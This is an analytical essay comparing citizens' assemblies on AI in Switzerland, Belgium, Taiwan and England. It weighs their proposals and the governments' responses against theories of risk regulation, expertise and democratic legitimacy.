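The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and each person received a questionnaire about AI and an invitation to spend four days discussing it. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend. The organizers drew 40 of them, adjusting the odds so that the assembly would resemble the region's population in age, sex, education and politics.

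The adjustment lowered the share of people who had been to university from about 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the final members. But no adjustment could correct for interest in the subject, since only 2.5% of the people invited had volunteered to spend two weekends discussing AI.

Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 57% highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 42% for the Swiss authorities, 10% for technology companies and under 2% for social media companies. Crime worried them most, with 81% very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking.

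The members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and two national politicians, and sorted their own concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend they narrowed these to five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI-generated ones, and responsible use. They wrote proposals on each issue, some for policymakers and others for society at large. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, though its English translation lists 19.

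The table pairs the survey's six concerns with the proposals that come closest to them.

| Concern | Very or extremely concerned | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime, and lessons on avoiding scams |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | An official label for work made by people |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Lessons on data protection, and an independent body to audit good practice |
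| AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | No specific proposal |
| Job losses | 59% | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and money for retraining |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | No specific proposal |

The assembly's priorities differed from those of the survey respondents. When respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Yet the assembly made work one of its five issues and wrote nothing specific about keeping powerful AI under control. The 40 members, meeting in Lausanne, may have found it easier to design a retraining fund than a Swiss rule for a model built in California. They may also have become less worried, since on average they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. The organizers say the assembly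 dropped one issue as a separate theme, but they do not name it.

The members did address control in the preamble to their proposals, which draws on their closing remarks. They opposed AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on its capacity to decide autonomously. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* takes its title from this passage and presents it as the participants' central message. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the project's web page, describes the proposals themselves as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control". The assembly expressed a wish without specifying which decisions AI should never make or who would enforce the limit, but anyone who read only the publicity would think it had proposed a rule on autonomous AI.

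Ninety percent of the survey's respondents thought AI systems should always tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but none of the proposals would require this either. The proposed label would instead certify what people have made.

The assembly also raised a worry that was missing from the survey's list of six harms. Members feared an "all-AI" world in which people depended on the technology and met each other less often, and they asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other social activities.

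The organizers had an interest in one of the results. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, gave the introductory lecture on the first day and spoke again on the second. The assembly later asked for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members rated the neutrality of EPFL's team at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently didn't feel pushed. It would have been harder for them to notice what they hadn't heard, such as what a trade unionist or a privacy lawyer might have said in the same slot. They might well have asked for the money anyway, since the region trusts universities so much.

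Neither the Swiss government nor the cantons appear to have published a reply. In September 2026 the project's web page still listed only the report. The government and the cantons had not commissioned the assembly, so they had not promised to answer it.

### Belgium's nine messages

In early 2024, when Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, its foreign ministry commissioned a panel of 60 citizens to discuss AI over three weekends. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that the organizers sent 16,200 letters and got 1,170 volunteers. They paid each participant €320 and arranged childcare. They also recruited extra young people because 16- and 17-year-olds were about to vote in European elections for the first time.

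The panel agreed almost unanimously on nine messages. Its members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested exploring a universal basic income. They asked for international agreements on AI, led by the EU, and for regulators to count the energy and water that AI uses. They also worried about the power of a few mostly non-European companies, though they admitted they had not fully developed their view on the economy. They proposed a separate panel on it.

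Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by one of the organizers, reports that even after learning what the EU's AI Act contained, panel members wanted stricter rules on two points. They wanted the law to treat deepfakes as high-risk, and they wanted people involved throughout any important decision that uses AI, not only at the end. The first disagreement may be partly about words, because "high-risk" in the Act is a legal category with its own duties for uses such as hiring, and a deepfake can fall outside it even if legislators consider deepfakes harmful.

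The members' opinions of AI improved. On a five-point scale, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. There was no control group, so some of the change could have had causes other than the assembly. Work was still the first of their nine messages. Members who no longer saw AI as much of a threat to jobs still wanted a policy on jobs, which suggests that the demand didn't depend on pessimism about employment.

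On 25 May 2024 the panel presented its report to Belgian and European politicians, companies and civil-society groups. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* records what officials said. The prime minister thanked the members and told them it was now up to politicians to continue the work. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said their vision could inspire all levels of government. The presidency's coordinator was satisfied with the result. In these statements, no official accepted or rejected a particular message, and no formal reply seems to have followed.

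The timing made it harder to give the panel a real answer. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act in March, before the panel's second weekend, and the member states gave their final approval four days before the closing ceremony. By the time an announcement published by Press Club acknowledged that the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment were still some distance from EU policy, it was too late to change the Act.

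The format also made it easy for the government to welcome the panel's vision without committing to any policy. The organizers had suggested that members describe how AI should develop rather than make recommendations, because technical advice might soon be out of date. If the panel had asked for a specific amendment to the law, ministers would have had to support it or explain why they didn't.

### Taiwan and England

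The strongest case that a citizens' assembly on AI changed the law comes from Taiwan. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how 447 people met online in small groups on 23 March 2024 to discuss using AI against false information and deepfakes. The government called the event an assembly, but it followed the method of a deliberative poll.

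Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has said that three of the participants' ideas survived a final vote, that more than 85% were happy with the package and that it "became law". Taiwan passed an anti-fraud act that July. By Tang's account, deepfake scam advertisements fell by more than 94%.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gives a more cautious description in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. It reports that some participants wanted large platforms to regulate themselves better, while others wanted strict government standards, heavy fines and the suspension of harmful AI systems. The ministry says the results "correspond" to an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed, which made advertising platforms responsible for keeping out fraud and required them to disclose deepfakes of people in advertisements. A bill can correspond to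 what citizens want even if officials were already planning it. Tang dates the draft to May, after the assembly, so the assembly could have influenced it, but nobody has traced a clause of the act back to the discussion.

The ministry's response was nonetheless the most concrete of the four. Less than a month after the event, it met international technology companies to discuss the participants' concerns, and the companies spoke favourably of letting a government centre evaluate their language models.

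In England, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a People's Panel on AI during the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The group's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) lists the panel's recommendations, the first of which was a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as governments and impartial experts. Two weeks later, the group asked readers in its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) to tell it where anyone was using the recommendations. The British government appears never to have published a reply.

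### Breyer and Sunstein on public fear

Perhaps officials are right not to follow such groups too closely. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued that public fear led the government to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. He had heard a case about a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. One company objected to spending a further $9.3 million on burning the soil. No children played at the site, because it was a swamp, but the burning would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of dirt there from 70 to 245.

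Breyer described a cycle in which alarming news frightens the public, Congress responds with rigid laws, and regulators who lack good data err on the side of caution. He wanted a small corps of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to compare risks across government and move money to where it would save the most lives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained the fear psychologically. He argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and that they stop paying attention to the probability of an outcome when it is frightening enough. He thought regulators should compare the costs and benefits of each rule and respond to people's values but not to their mistakes.

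A civil servant of this kind would ask the Belgian panel how many people deepfakes have harmed, how badly, and whether stricter duties on developers would have protected them. The answers might show that the money would do more good elsewhere. Evidence like the FBI's figures, in which investment scams cost victims far more than cloned voices do, could change a regulator's priorities.

Breyer's argument for relying on trained officials is weaker for AI than it was for polluted soil, because his civil servants could at least estimate how much of a chemical would make a child ill. No comparable estimates exist for AI that manipulates voters or escapes control. Experts have forecast AI's progress better than the public has, but their forecasts of harm are mostly untested. Trained officials might still make fewer mistakes than a frightened public, though for many AI risks nobody can yet show that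 they would.

### Judgments that express values

Paul Slovic, whose studies of dread and unfamiliar hazards helped start this debate, argued that experts can't measure risk without making value judgments. In a 1999 essay, he used the example of American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, fatal accidents fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner employed. An analyst has to choose whether to measure risk by the coal the country gets or by the people who mine it, and training in statistics doesn't settle the choice.

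An AI hiring program could make fewer mistakes than the system it replaces but treat older applicants worse. For example, it might wrongly reject 60 of every 1,000 applicants, down from 100, but 50 of those 60 might be over 55, compared with 20 of the earlier 100. Whether to adopt it depends on how much fairness between age groups matters, and a software engineer has no special authority on that.

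In 2006 Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that he had mistaken disputes about values for errors of reasoning. On their theory of cultural cognition, people who disagree about guns or nuclear power are partly disagreeing about what a good society looks like. If officials treat one side's fears as mistakes to be corrected, they take a side in that dispute while appearing neutral.

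Sunstein answered that cultural cognition was largely another form of the limited reasoning he had described, since people with little information tend to believe what their group believes. He has a point. If someone's loyalties lead her to think that a safe chemical is deadly, her values deserve respect but her estimate is still wrong. If Kahan and his colleagues are right, this problem is harder to solve, because officials can't easily separate the public's values from its mistakes.

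An assembly can help separate them, because its members have to give reasons. The Belgian panel accepted that both doctors and AI make mistakes, and some members thought AI might make diagnoses more objective. The panel still wanted a doctor to make the final decision, because people can hold a doctor to account. Better accuracy figures would not refute that reason. The desire for accountability may also explain why so few Americans would leave their medical scans to AI alone.

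Other conclusions mix values with predictions. The Swiss proposal to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses is based partly on the judgment that those who profit should pay for the damage. It also assumes that officials could identify the jobs lost to AI and that providers wouldn't leave the Swiss market. An economist could accept the judgment but reject the tax because they doubt these assumptions. Members of the Belgian panel seem to have understood this difference, since they said they lacked the information to settle economic questions.

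### The people who stayed at home

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, offers a way to combine informed judgment with public values. He argues that experts and lobbyists are well informed but represent only part of the population, while a random sample that has heard both sides can represent all of it. He therefore thinks policymakers should consider the sample's conclusions, though not automatically make them law. Nenad Stojanović, who helped organize the Swiss assembly, describes the assembly as turning "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment".

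The claim requires a sample that resembles the public. About one in 175 invited people took part in the Swiss assembly, one in 270 in the Belgian panel and roughly one in 450 in Taiwan's. Nobody knows how the rest would have reacted to the same discussions.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting an assembly decide for everyone means asking the citizens who took no part to defer blindly. This objection would apply even if the assembly were a perfect sample of the public, because those citizens did not hear the evidence, did not choose the members and cannot vote them out. Lafont also points out that participants resemble the public when they arrive, but if the deliberation works, many of them leave with different opinions.

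Members of the Belgian assembly, for example, started out uneasy about AI and finished fairly trusting. A clerk in Liège who still worries about losing her job could reasonably ask why the opinions of 60 people who have stopped worrying should count as hers. Telling her that she would have agreed with them if she had been there wouldn't help much, because she wasn't there and may not believe it.

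Most citizens take no part in parliament's debates either, but they elect its members and can remove them. Lafont objects to deferring to experts or to assemblies because both leave most people obeying rules that nobody has justified to them. She would use assemblies to challenge existing policies, bring neglected subjects into public debate and give other citizens arguments to consider.

Ireland has tried something close to this. A citizens' assembly recommended liberalizing the abortion law, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly informed the debate, but voters could overrule it. In March 2024 voters rejected two constitutional changes, on the family and on care, that came from another assembly's recommendations, although the government had altered some of the wording. Those defeats show that an assembly can't always predict what the wider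 public will accept.

An Irish parliamentary committee wants a citizens' assembly on AI. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* lists the assembly among the committee's 85 recommendations, and according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee repeated the call in June 2026. A referendum could settle a broad principle, such as whether a person must make the final decision on welfare claims, but it would be a clumsy way to approve the technical rules that would follow.

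### Being heard and getting results

People can accept a decision because they had a say in it or because it works. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy, and a policy can have one without the other. Suppose one city lets residents write the rules for assigning public housing, and the rules turn out to leave disabled applicants waiting twice as long. In another city, officials consult nobody and write rules that work well for everyone, but residents may have no way to object if the next rules are worse.

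Breyer's argument is almost entirely about results, so it is only as strong as the evidence that experts would achieve better ones. Lafont's is mostly about people having a say. Fishkin hopes deliberation will provide both, by making the public's contribution well informed. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that people should be able to trace how a deliberation affected the outcome. Weinberg notes a common complaint that officials receive recommendations and then give an unclear answer or none. The Belgian panel had an audience, but it largely fell short of this standard.

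In a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 60% of UK adults felt they lacked meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites this survey and reports a call for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The call came from 99 people at a stakeholder event, many of them from government, the health service, finance and universities, so it isn't itself evidence that the public wants one.

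Holding an assembly and then ignoring it could reduce support for the political process. In a survey experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere asked 3,102 Belgians to judge different ways of making a decision. Compared with when politicians decided without a citizens' panel, people supported the political process more when the government adopted a panel's recommendations and less when it rejected them.

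Respondents in that experiment read about an imagined case, and their reactions may have faded by the next day. Most people also never hear about real panels. Few journalists came to the Belgian one, and its members complained about the lack of coverage. Failing to respond to a panel is unlikely to damage trust across the whole country, because so few people know the panel took place.

The participants do know, and they can react strongly. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In early 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for an assembly on AI. The Belgian organizers measured trust in the federal government, which hardly changed (2.9 before and 3.0 after), but they took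 the second measurement at the end of the last weekend, before officials had responded.

Being heard may also matter less than people's reactions to rejected panels suggest. Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues ran many experiments on why people accept political decisions. Fair procedures helped, but whether people liked the outcome mattered far more. A worker who loses his job to AI is therefore unlikely to be consoled because a citizens' assembly discussed the matter first. Some of the anger at a government that rejects a panel's advice could also be ordinary disappointment among people who wanted what the panel wanted.

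Governments can still avoid the worst of these problems with little effort. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, advises authorities to commit publicly to answering the recommendations of any assembly they commission. They can reject a recommendation, as long as they give reasons that members and other citizens can dispute. La Liberté's *Initiative à Genève pour des assemblées citoyennes thématiques* (2026) reports that campaigners in Geneva launched an initiative in June to allow citizens' assemblies on particular themes under the cantonal constitution, alongside the elected parliament.

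The Swiss government also has an opportunity to respond to the assembly in Lausanne. The Federal Office of Justice has until the end of 2026 to prepare a preliminary draft of rules to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to its *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025*. The office held its own consultation day five days before the assembly first met. When it publishes the draft, it could list which of the assembly's proposals it used and explain why it left out the others.
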